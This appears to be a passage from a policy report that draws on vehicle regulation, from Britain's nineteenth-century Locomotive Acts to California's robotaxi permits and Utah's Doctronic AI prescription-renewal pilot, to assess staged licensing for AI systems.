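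Evidence from abroad was available, but it was mostly about performance. According to Hansard, when G. J. Shaw-Lefevre introduced an earlier bill in 1895, he cited a petrol car that had just won a run between Paris and Bordeaux at 15 miles an hour, and said horses feared such cars no more than ordinary traffic. A win over that distance is good evidence that a car is reliable, but little evidence of what happens when a child runs out in front of it.

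National figures for road deaths in Great Britain begin only in 1926, when the Department for Transport's historical series gives 4,886. Deaths had risen to 7,305 by 1930, the year Parliament removed the speed limit for cars, so a falling death toll was not the reason for removing it. Ministers made road deaths a central reason for the 1934 Act, in a year when 7,343 people died. That Act restricted what drivers could do, and of all the changes since 1861 it is the one most clearly linked to measured harm.

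Road deaths fell to 6,502 in 1935, a drop of about 11%. The speed limit and the driving test both began that year, and new pedestrian crossings were spreading, so it is impossible to tell from the total which of them helped. The test is the least likely to explain much of the fall, because it was compulsory for only half the year and most drivers were exempt.

### Railways, horses and a late start

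Many popular histories treat the Acts as a conspiracy against the car. The Independent says the 1865 Act followed "intense lobbying" by the railways and operators of horse-drawn carriages. Both stood to lose trade, so the claim is plausible, but it is disputed and the parliamentary record gives it little support.

According to Hansard, the bill's three sponsors presented it as a measure for "agricultural and other purposes". Its keenest supporters were landowners who used engines. Hansard records that John Greenwood, who tried to defeat the bill at its last stage in the Commons, argued that the roads were too narrow and too weak. A railway company that wanted to keep engines off the road would also have done better to defend the law of 1861, which let the Home Secretary confine them to the middle of the night.

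Railway interests could still have influenced the Act privately. Many members had money in railways, and Hansard would not record a private conversation with a minister. But the Act's severity does not show that railway interests wrote it, because the debates provide another explanation for most of that severity.

Part of the story may come from an earlier period. In the 1830s a few inventors ran steam coaches for passengers, and the trusts that managed toll roads obstructed them. A Commons committee found in 1831 that on one road near Liverpool a steam carriage would have to pay £2 8s where a loaded stagecoach paid 4s. A member in the 1877 debate recalled that opponents of a steam carriage near Glasgow had raised the tolls and then covered the road with broken stone. He said the strain eventually burst the boiler and killed the passengers. He was speaking some forty years later and clearly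 favoured the engines. But the tolls alone show that people who owned roads were hostile to steam long before the red flag.

The competing interests were more visible in 1896. Lord Harris said that light vehicles might make farmers practically independent of light railways, the cheap rural lines that the government was promoting that year. Lord Clifden thought this prospect was one reason for the bill's ban on towing, and he objected to the ban. Parliament then relaxed it to allow one trailer. When Chaplin told the Commons that cars might one day compete with light railways, members laughed. James Daly feared for Irish horse-breeding, and Dr Tanner spoke up for London's cabmen. Whatever part these interests played in writing the 1865 law, by 1896 they were too weak to save it.

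Critics have a better case when they argue that the Acts held back British motoring. Shaw-Lefevre said the law had "practically prohibited" light cars, and Chaplin told the Commons that foreigners held the chief patents. In a question recorded in Hansard in May 1895, Dadabhai Naoroji contrasted Paris, where electric and petrol vehicles ran freely, with London, where they required three attendants. The law also hindered owners of heavy engines. *Traction Engine Usage* (2021) reprints evidence from the Earl of Ancaster, who had used engines on his land for 20 years and said the law stopped him from using them as much as he wished.

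But for most of the period there were no petrol cars. Carl Benz patented his in Germany in 1886, and French firms began regular sales only around 1891. The Acts can therefore account for roughly five to ten years of delay in petrol cars, not the full 31 years between 1865 and 1896. The loss may have been greater for light steam carriages, which British engineers could have developed much earlier, but nobody can say how many people would have bought one. Dr Tanner's complaint that a car cost £250 and would break down within a fortnight was partly a joke, but early cars were expensive and unreliable.

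Enforcement was also patchy. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis drove a French-built car from Southampton to Datchet and on to Malvern without trouble from the police, and afterwards tried to provoke a prosecution. But a manufacturer could not sensibly build a business on rich enthusiasts like Ellis who were willing to ignore the law.

France and Germany also regulated early motorists. In 1888 the authorities in Baden gave Benz written permission for test drives around Mannheim. From August 1893 the Paris police required drivers to hold a certificate of competence, more than forty years before Britain had a compulsory test. They also limited cars to 12 kilometres an hour in the city and 20 outside it, and the higher limit was about the same as Britain's 12 miles an hour in 1896. French makers nevertheless led the world in the 1890s. A rule that a driver could satisfy evidently did much less harm than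 Britain's requirement for two more people and a walking pace.

Later output also suggests that the law was only one of several influences. Common estimates put 1913 output at about 45,000 vehicles in France, 34,000 in Britain and 20,000 in Germany. Britain had started late but had overtaken Germany, where Benz built his first car. Home market size, car prices and factory methods must account for much of the difference.

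### What the roads can say about staged permission

British road law is a weak precedent for staged licensing because it lacked the essential part, a link between a vehicle's record and what it was allowed to do next. It therefore cannot show that such a link works. It also cannot show that Britain would have been better off with no limits at all, because nobody counted road deaths nationally before 1926 and the early Acts have no comparison group. Horses killed people too, so even a complete list of accidents with engines would not show whether the roads had become more dangerous.

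The history is more useful for showing that a restriction can persist when nobody has to review it. A speed limit meant to last six months was still in force years later, and an Act meant to last three years lasted 27. Officials could keep the limits in place by doing nothing, without ever deciding that cars were unsafe. A staged licence for AI would run the same risk unless its restrictions lapsed when the regulator missed a review deadline. But that automatic lapse would carry the same danger as the automatic licences in the Cicero Institute's bill.

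Britain's experience also suggests that the first permission should be wide enough to produce evidence. The 1865 rules let traction engines keep working, so farmers learned about them and horses got used to them. The same rules prevented nearly all use of light cars, so by 1896 ministers knew little more about the cars than they would have under an outright ban. Similarly, if an AI system may act only when three people watch every step, its regulator could end up with a spotless record that covers very little of the work the system is meant to do.

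## Automated vehicles and permits tied to conditions

California's permits for automated vehicles provide the link that British road law lacked. Before a company can run a car without a human driver, it has to log a set number of test miles in the conditions where the car will operate. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can later withdraw permission to drive in some of those conditions. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, but let it keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

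### From a test driver to paying passengers

In California, companies could test automated vehicles with a driver from September 2014, and from April 2018 they could apply to test without one or to offer cars for public use, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The DMV adopted a thorough revision of its rules on 28 April 2026.

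California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* contains the current rules for testing. A company must first test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain (ODD) in which it wants to drive, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It may then test on public roads with a trained driver in the driver's seat. After 50,000 miles it may apply to test with that seat empty, and after another 50,000 it may apply to deploy the cars, which means running them outside a test programme.

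Fifty thousand miles is roughly what one American drives in four years. That distance is enough to show that a car handles junctions badly, but it reveals almost nothing about serious crashes, because they are much rarer.

A company that wants to charge passengers needs a further permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV judges whether the cars are safe on the road and the CPUC reviews a passenger safety plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a person for help, and what the company does if someone outside the car threatens them.

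| Permission | Who sits in the driver's seat | What the company needs first | Can it charge fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Trials under controlled conditions | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a test driver | No |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Not without the CPUC |
| Driverless passenger service | Nobody | The DMV's deployment permit and a passenger safety plan | Yes |

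According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test automated vehicles with a driver, six have permits to test without one, and only three have ever received a permit to deploy without one. The difficulty and expense of building a driverless car probably explain most of the drop. Each application costs only a few thousand dollars in fees, so the fees probably do little to protect the first permit holders from competition.

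### What a company declares, and how it asks for more

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* contains the deployment rules. The company itself identifies the operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It lists the conditions, such as bad weather or certain road types, in which the vehicles cannot work reliably, and describes what a car does when it meets one, which might be to pull over or let a remote driver take control. The company must also tell local authorities which roads it will use and at what times.

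An applicant for a deployment permit also submits a description of its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, along with crash reports and records of hard braking and of cars that got stuck in traffic. The DMV approves the application if it concludes from the evidence that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. A deployment permit has no expiry date, unlike a testing permit, which lasts two years.

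To widen the permit, the company must apply again before making any change on a fixed list, which includes adding a new area, road type or vehicle model, changing the hours or level of automation, and removing a restriction, such as one on weather. It needs an updated safety case, which may draw on simulation, and at least 25,000 more test miles across the intended ODD. Those miles can be driven with or without a test driver, but extending driverless testing requires a driver for them, so part of the operation returns to the first stage.

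This is quite close to the staged licence that supporters want for AI agents, but it has some odd gaps. The mileage minimum is the same whether a company adds one suburb or half the state. A company can also raise its top speed by up to 15 miles an hour without an amendment, though going from 25 to 40 miles an hour multiplies the energy of an impact by about 2.6.

The largest gap is that a new version of the driving system is not on the list, so a company can replace the software without asking for an amendment if the car's declared functions and conditions stay the same. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after companies said that "material" was unclear and the paperwork burdensome, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A good argument for dropping it is that a rule that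 delays every update also delays the ones that fix dangerous faults. But without the requirement, the permit is based on evidence about software that may no longer be in the car.

### What changed in 2026

The revised rules opened California to heavy driverless trucks, which must complete 500,000 miles at each stage, ten times as many as cars. They also gave officials more ways to respond to a problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. A fire chief can now order an area cleared, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

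Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

A less visible change, to what companies must report, may matter more for other kinds of AI. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. The count included routine and precautionary takeovers, so companies with cautious drivers looked worse. The DMV concluded that the count gave no meaningful insight into safety and replaced it with reports of system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. A regulator that counted how often clerks corrected the invoice agent would face the same problem, because the maker could improve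 its score by encouraging clerks to make fewer corrections.

### Waymo's expansion

In September 2021 the DMV gave deployment permits to Waymo and Cruise, which was owned mainly by General Motors. Waymo could use roads with limits of up to 65 miles an hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, with a safety driver. Cruise could drive with nobody on board, but only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. Both could operate in rain and light fog. In effect, Waymo had put off driving without a safety driver, Cruise had put off daytime driving and higher speeds, and the DMV accepted both choices.

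Waymo began driverless testing in 2018 in five towns around its headquarters in Mountain View. Its executives said they would expand the area as they gained "confidence and experience", Automotive Fleet reported. The first testing permit already covered driving by day and night, on highways, and in fog and light rain, so Waymo later expanded mostly into new territory. The CPUC's records show how paid driverless rides expanded.

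| Area added | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles; more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
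| More of Northern and Southern California; a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

The CPUC took about eight months on the first application and less than two on each of the next two, as one would hope when a company repeats something it has already done. The latest took six and a half months, and in May staff asked for more information about how Waymo prevents children from riding alone and protects riders during major disruptions. The approval let Waymo offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

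Waymo expanded its territory before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By then it had driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests on board, according to a company statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was using freeways in five of its 13 American operating areas.

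### What the crash record covers

Waymo has published more evidence of safety than most developers of autonomous systems, and its results are very good. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory federal crash reports and counted them regardless of fault. They used police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

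Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, though the uncertainty range was wide (39% to 99%) because such crashes are rare. Waymo later put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91%, as CBS News reported in November 2025.

Waymo's employees chose the method, and some of their choices affect the results. For example, people often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human figure for injury crashes. This adjustment is reasonable, and although it makes Waymo look better, it can explain at most a small part of such a wide gap.

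Insurance claims provide a partial check, since they don't depend on police reports. Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re, Tilia Gode and colleagues compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024). Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower and its bodily-injury claims 92% lower. The gap was nearly as large when the comparison included only people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Some of the researchers worked for Waymo, so the study is not fully independent, but an insurer stands to lose money if it misjudges the risk.

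A regulator could reasonably treat these results as strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on the streets where they ran. But the crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways, which Waymo opened to the public after the study period ended.

### Two demotions

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

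On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. This returned Cruise to the first stage, where it could still test with a driver.

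The DMV gave two main reasons: the cars were unsafe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials what it showed. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

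The second reason matters beyond Cruise, because staged licences depend on records that licence holders mostly collect themselves. A single crash might have justified a limit on speed or a repair to the software. But once the regulator doubted Cruise's account of the crash, it had little basis for deciding which narrower permission would be safe. Cruise never returned to driverless service in California, though the suspension was probably not the only cause. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

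The DMV's action against Waymo three years later was much narrower. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another recent incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The DMV said repeated entry into construction zones made driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety".

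After similar incidents on 18 May, Waymo had halted freeway rides nationwide, updated its software and resumed them in late July. The November incidents show that the fix, or at least the testing of it, was not good enough.

Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV therefore acted before the problem could show up in a crash comparison. That seems right, because a construction worker on foot has no protection from a car at freeway speed. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record and still deserve a demotion in part of its domain.

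A requirement to drive through a certain number of construction zones would have been more useful than a longer mileage requirement. Neither more miles nor the millions of freeway miles already driven would necessarily have exposed the fault. If active roadworks occupied one freeway mile in 500, then 25,000 miles of driving spread evenly across the freeways would include only 50 miles of roadworks.

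As of 17 November, Waymo was still carrying passengers on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week across its markets. It had voluntarily stopped using freeways in other states. To return to California's freeways, it has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). The DMV has not announced how many zones it will require or what error rate it will accept. The rules require only that it be satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies. This lets officials use their judgement, but Waymo can't know in advance how much evidence is enough, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the DMV has asked for too little.

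### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding standard than California's test of unreasonable risk. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The average across all drivers is a lower standard because it includes careless and incompetent driving. About three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, for example, so a system that drove only as well as a typical sober person could be safer than average by a fair margin. Waymo's results are probably good enough to meet the British standard on surface streets, but the published comparisons were not designed to test that.

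Under the Act, a minister authorises a vehicle to use particular self-driving features in particular places and circumstances. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in those conditions without anybody watching the road. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for keeping it up to standard. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

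The Act is clearest on who is responsible for mistakes. If a feature needs a person who can take over, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for insurance and seat belts, and for driving once the car has properly handed back control. The regulator can fine the responsible company, restrict the vehicle's authorisation or withdraw it. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information about safety. Cruise's conduct in 2023 shows why Parliament might want that offence. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

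Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but to allow small pilots of driverless taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026. Waymo and the British company Wayve both announced plans for London. The pilots use a separate permit for passenger services, which can last up to five years and set conditions on where the vehicles go. The local licensing authority must also consent to any service that resembles a taxi or minicab.

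### A speed limit raised from 60 to 130

The United Nations provides the clearest recent case of regulators widening a domain before there was much of a track record. Its Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on a motorway. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. When the regulation came into force in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. In practice, this confined them to traffic jams. In June 2022 the member countries voted to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes, effective January 2023.

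They had very little evidence from use. Honda had leased 100 cars with such a system in Japan since March 2021. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021 but began selling its system in Germany only in May 2022, about a month before the vote. These cars used the systems only at low speeds, so even a perfect record would have been a poor guide to what happens at 130 km/h.

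The case for the change therefore rested mainly on engineering requirements and simulation. The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver for judging which crashes a system should avoid when another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. If the brakes reach full force immediately, the driver needs about 37 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 127 metres from 130 km/h, so a system approved for the higher speed must detect hazards much further ahead.

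Konstantinos Mattas, Giovanni Albano and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's research centre, compared several such models in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles in international regulations* (2022), using simulated motorway driving. Simulation suits this question well because it can produce thousands of cut-ins that would be too dangerous to stage. It helps much less with situations nobody thought to simulate, which could easily include an oddly marked construction zone.

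National authorities still have to approve each system, so raising the limit did not by itself allow automated driving at 130 km/h on the motorway. In December 2024, two and a half years after the vote, Germany approved the Mercedes system for 95 km/h. Raising the maximum speed that authorities may approve seems reasonable, since manufacturers had little reason to develop a faster system that could never be legal, but it would have been reckless to let existing systems drive at that speed without further approval. A regulator for AI agents should likewise separate decisions about the most it may permit from decisions about what a particular system may do.

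### Whether the maker should draw the boundary

Critics object that a company that defines its own ODD sets the standard it will be judged by. In California, the company does write the first draft of its ODD, and the DMV has conceded some points about how detailed it must be. The DMV originally wanted truck companies to list every specific route, but accepted that this would be too burdensome as fleets grew.

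The DMV replies that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used and may have outside experts review the answer. After it issues a permit, it requires regular data reports and can demand information about incidents or shrink the operational design domain (ODD). This division of labour is sensible because the company knows best what its sensors can't detect, but it works only if the regulator has the staff to challenge a weak safety case.

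Waymo's freeway trouble suggests that the critics are worried about the wrong part of the boundary. Its cars were permitted on freeways but handled construction zones there badly. Excluding those zones from the permitted domain would not have solved this, because roadworks move and a car has to recognise them to stay out. A company can use a digital map to keep cars within a district, but any boundary that depends on weather, roadworks or other people's behaviour relies on the system's own perception. An invoice agent that may pay only "ordinary" invoices has the same weakness, because it has to judge which invoices are ordinary.

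### Whether boundaries follow commerce

Robotaxi companies go where the customers are. Waymo's Peninsula expansion included kerbside service at San José's airport, and business groups made up a large share of the 29 organisations and individuals that supported its 2026 application. Groups for blind people and cyclists also supported it.

SAE International accepts that companies may consider revenue when choosing an operational design domain (ODD). This is harmless if a company picks the most profitable district among those where it can drive safely. The danger is that it will ask for a profitable district before it is ready, and the required test miles are meant to catch that. When the DMV widened the area where Waymo could operate in November 2025, the company had not announced when it would serve much of it. Waymo was therefore allowed to operate in more places than it served, and could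 choose the order in which to expand there.

Commercial interests also oppose expansion. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee protested Waymo's application, partly on the grounds that it would hurt taxi drivers. CPUC staff replied that competition and local control were policy questions for a separate rulemaking, and that they could consider only whether the passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. Because of this limit, new companies don't have to win their rivals' support in every city.

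The same reply is less convincing on the agency's other complaint, that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, for which it cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Staff said the safety of the cars on public roads was a matter for the DMV, which had approved the expansion a month before the power cut. They got Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, but neither their approval nor the DMV's included a new decision on whether San Diego's streets could cope with such a disruption.

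### Different rules for the same car

Until April 2026, a driverless truck could operate in Texas but not in California, though it would be no more dangerous in California. Aurora, a Silicon Valley company, tested its trucks in Texas (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). Carrier Atlas, a trade site, describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states.

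Some differences between states' rules are justified, because snow, road design, traffic and the risk that voters will accept all vary. But roadworks in Phoenix are not obviously easier to recognise than roadworks in Burlingame. Waymo evidently agreed, because it stopped using freeways everywhere after California acted. A less cautious company could have kept using them in the other states until officials there intervened.

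California now accepts some evidence from elsewhere. A truck company can drive up to 400,000 of its 500,000 test miles in other states if conditions such as road type, speed, climate and signs are comparable, and if it files the same reports that California requires. A robotaxi company gets no such allowance, which is hard to justify. Ten million miles in Phoenix would be better evidence of how a car reacts to a child in the road than another 50,000 miles in California, though they would not show that it can manage San Francisco's hills and fog.

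Regulators also disagree about how local the decision should be. According to Waymo's reply to the protests, the CPUC had already refused to give cities a veto because it would create a patchwork of rules. Britain gives local licensing authorities a veto over taxi-like pilots. A city knows where its ambulances and buses need to go, so it makes sense to consult it about particular streets and hours. It can contribute much less on whether the software can recognise a pedestrian, and proving this again in every city would cost a company a lot of money when regulators could share the evidence.

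## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system made by Doctronic handle prescription renewal requests. The state's agreement with Doctronic would reduce doctors' supervision in three phases, which makes it one of the clearest examples so far of a staged licence for a system built on language models. The pilot's published results come from the first phase, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so they are much weaker evidence of how safely the AI would act alone than of how well it advises doctors.

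### An office that can set rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows the office to sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets a company use an AI product despite a state rule that would block it. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which oversees the state's licensed professions.

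The first term of an agreement can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of 12 months each. The office must audit the company regularly during the agreement and can end it at any time for any reason.

Under the Act, a participant has no property right or licence to take part. The agreement is still a licence in substance, but without a property right, a company would have weak grounds to sue to keep its permission. Utah therefore has less reason than Britain's healthcare commissioners to worry that lawsuits will delay a demotion.

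### What Doctronic's AI may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew a Utah resident's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug and it appears on a list of 192 entries. The list includes vitamin E, melatonin, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

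Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. It now lists 190 drugs, after the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills.

To make the AI's renewals lawful under state rules, the Division promised not to treat them as unlicensed practice. It also treats certain telehealth duties, such as documenting a patient's history, as met if the AI follows the agreed steps. Finally, it promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber if they rely on the AI and have no contact with the patient.

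This last promise is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says that every order has "an accountable practitioner" behind it and that licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. The physician still has some responsibility, because a patient can sue, but is less accountable if the licensing body has agreed not to act.

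All other law still applies, including federal law, privacy law and patients' right to seek compensation. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. Every month it must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about, along with a random sample of its conversations. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns about. This safeguard is limited, because a patient who faints from a blood-pressure drug will probably go to the nearest hospital, which doesn't have to tell Doctronic.

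### From request to pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next the AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects and allergies they have, what else they take, and whether they have been ill or had the necessary blood tests.

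If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends it to the pharmacy, labeled as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician ("escalation" in the agreement). The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to a physician.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. Ordinary software can check whether a drug is on the list, but the AI itself has to judge whether a case is too complex, based on what the patient chooses to mention.

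### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Physicians' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | The AI's approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken to renew |

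The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients in total, regardless of drug. According to the office's FAQ, the office later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Accounts of the pilot differ on which count applies, but both are correct for different dates. The office must still approve each move to phase two.

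The new rule is a clear improvement because, under the old one, a system could have qualified on blood-pressure pills and then renewed blood thinners with hardly any track record on them. The drug list has nine classes. If the office uses these as its groups, moving the whole list out of phase one will take at least 2,250 prescriptions. But one patient can account for several prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions may involve far fewer than 250 people.

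In phase two, physicians must review every case from the next 1,000 patients. The signed agreement requires this and allows sampling only in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also conflicts with the agreement here, reporting that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. The state repeated in April that phase two requires review soon after each prescription, and the contract changes in its FAQ don't include a switch to sampling.

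A bigger problem is that the agreement lists what to measure but not the results required for promotion. One measure, the share of requests the AI approves, does not test safety, since an AI that approved everything would score 100%. The office can refuse to promote Doctronic, but neither the company nor the public can tell from the agreement how often the AI's decisions must match physicians'.

Utah has set more exact standards for later pilots. For those in which an AI diagnoses and treats a narrow set of conditions, the FAQ requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed mandatory stops.

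### The first five months

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. It also covered a different task from prescription renewal, since diagnosing a sore throat is not much like deciding whether a heart patient should stay on the same pills for another three months.

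In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Reviewers called 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

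Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, but the number can't be inferred from that, because the office could have kept the pilot in phase one after the 250th patient. For a hypothetical 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
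|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| The AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| The AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The AI and the first physician agreed in about 85% of cases, counting both renewals and escalations. Most of the disagreements are not alarming. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a patient's time, and a physician can request a lab result without having found the renewal dangerous. A regulator should study most closely the 22 renewals that neither physician approved.

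The review procedure biased the 97% figure in the system's favor. A second physician saw a recommended renewal only if the first had doubts about it, so the second review could only raise the figure. If both physicians had been required to approve each renewal, the figure could not have been higher than 91%. It would have been about 86% if the second physician had questioned even 5% of the renewals that the first approved.

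Doctronic's AI would fail the 95% test in Utah's later diagnostic pilots if only the first reviewer's agreement counted, but pass if either reviewer's did, so this choice could decide whether an AI is promoted. The comparison is rough because the pilots may define agreement somewhat differently, but a pass mark is of little use until the state also specifies whose agreement counts.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic needs high agreement to advance. They weren't necessarily dishonest, and they did question about one in eleven recommended renewals. But they were checking decisions the AI had already made, which makes it easier to agree. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, a reviewer would have had no reason to worry about a blood thinner.

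The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This would be a good result, since physicians often differ. But the published percentages can't establish it, because the second physicians saw only disputed cases, which are bound to produce more disagreement than ordinary ones.

The safety record is also encouraging but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses. The office thought that existing safeguards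 made harm to typical users unlikely. That is a fair conclusion about typical users, because a fraudster gains little from a cholesterol pill and the AI has hard stops for controlled drugs.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state said it was in no hurry. Tuning would probably help some of the 87 patients in 1,000 who waited unnecessarily, but it would also change the system's risk threshold, so the 91% agreement figure would no longer apply. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned about such changes, which may get less scrutiny than the original product.

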